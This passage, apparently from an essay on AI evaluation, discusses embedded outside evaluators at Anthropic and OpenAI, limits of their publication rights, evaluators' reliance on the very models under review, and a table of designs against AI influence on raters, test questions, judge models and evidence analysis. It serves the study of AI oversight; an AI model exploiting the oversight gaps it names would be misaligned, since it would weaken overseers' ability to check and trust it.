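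The largest companies have recently given some outsiders much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

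In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These rights to publish matter because a company that cannot veto a report cannot simply suppress an unwelcome conclusion. But readers may still be unable to check the conclusion, as with METR's redacted report on AI research at Anthropic. An agreed scope can also keep evaluators from examining a problem at all, and a publication delay could hold back a warning until after a model's release.

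The comparison with bank examiners also makes METR's position look stronger than it is, because examiners have legal powers, while METR has an agreement that depends on the company's goodwill. That dependence could make evaluators cautious about what they write, though it isn't evidence that METR has softened a report.

### Independent of the company but not of its models

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes it fairly independent of the companies, but it is much less independent of their models. Some of its technical staff work with Claude, and the investigation at OpenAI relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Working inside a company could increase this dependence if evaluators start using the same tools as the staff around them.

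Adding a second outside evaluator may not help if both evaluators use the same AI model to read the evidence. Suppose each misses 20% of serious problems. If their errors are independent, both miss the same problem only 4% of the time. If the shared model's omissions cause all their misses, both miss the same 20% of problems, however different their funding and staff.

Evaluators could show where an evaluation depends on AI models by stating which model they used for each step. If a company doesn't want a rival's model to recheck its confidential records, evaluators could run an open model on the company's own computers, though that model might be weaker.

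The table matches each kind of influence to the designs that address it.

| What the AI system influences | Designs that help | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' standards | Mixing old work in with the new; for self-ratings, asking people to rate their earlier selves again | Leniency towards the newest work only; the wish to report progress |
| Criteria | Grading old and new work with both the old and the new scoring guide; several separate measures | Qualities that neither guide includes |
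| The no-AI baseline | Records from before adoption; paying people to do randomly chosen tasks without AI | Tasks and people missing from the trial; skills already lost |
| The outcome record | Hiding a few randomly chosen predictions | Staff who have come to rely on the predictions |
| Test questions | Keeping a random sample of rejected questions; shared questions between editions; private random tests; expiry dates | Leaks that affect all the shared questions; tasks nobody has thought of |
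| The judge model | A saved version; rescoring when the judge changes; judges from several companies; new human judgments | Errors that most judges share; mistakes that people also make |
| The analysis of evidence | Outside evaluators who can publish; another company's model; people who read random excerpts | Redacted evidence; rare events; errors common to both models |
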